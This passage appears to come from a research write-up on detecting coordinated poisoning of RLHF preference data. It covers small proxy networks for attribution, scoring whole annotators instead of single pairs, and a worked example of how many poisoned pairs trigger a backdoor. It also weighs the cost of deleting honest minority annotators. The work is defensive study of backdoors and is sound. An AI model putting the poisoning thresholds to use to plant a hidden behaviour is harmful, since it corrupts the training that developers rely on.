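On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, attribution scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller predicted a large classifier's losses nearly as well as the classifier's own scores did. But both predicted poorly, with rank correlations of only 0.19 and 0.21, so the result is weak evidence that small networks can replace large ones for attribution. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry blame the low correlations on current estimation methods and the randomness of training. The tests also used random subsets of the data, which rarely remove most of a coordinated group.

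Proxies are probably less reliable for poisoned data than for ordinary data. Fu et al. and Sanderson et al. both found attacks that worked much better on larger models than on small ones. If the proxy does not learn the backdoor, its matrix will not contain the block. A developer could still use a proxy to find suspicious groups, then test them by removing them and retraining the full-size model, but finding no block in the proxy's matrix would be weak evidence of safety.

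### Scoring annotators instead of pairs

Grouping by annotator would save more computation than shrinking the model and make the poison easier to detect. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) proposes scoring groups partly because removing one example among billions is unlikely to change a model measurably. With 40 annotators, the matrix has only 1,600 entries. The target for each column could be the average reward margin on one annotator's pairs, and a few hundred training runs might be enough to fit the matrix.

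In the threshold game, sampling whole annotators instead of individual pairs makes the signal much less likely to disappear because of saturation. Suppose five annotators supply 40 poisoned pairs each, and the attack works when a run includes at least 80 of the 200. If each run includes a random half of the pairs, it almost always has enough poison, so each poisoned pair gets a weight of only about 0.0008. If each run instead includes a random half of the annotators, the number of poisoned pairs changes 40 at a time, and each poisoning annotator gets a weight of 0.25.

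These benefits depend on knowing who labelled what. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that MultiPref, a public preference dataset, identifies its annotators but HelpSteer2 does not, so for HelpSteer2 the paper used each annotation's position in place of an annotator ID, which may add noise. Even when a dataset includes annotator IDs, each ID identifies an account, and one person may control several. The matrix could still reveal such accounts as a block if their labels push in the same direction.

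Grouping makes mistakes more harmful, because deleting an annotator also deletes that person's good labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), filtering out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not have screened those annotators out in advance. Before deleting a suspicious block of annotators, a developer could ask new people with relevant knowledge to label some of the same pairs without seeing the original labels. If the new labels matched the originals, that would suggest a real minority preference. Collecting them would cost far less than another hundred training runs.
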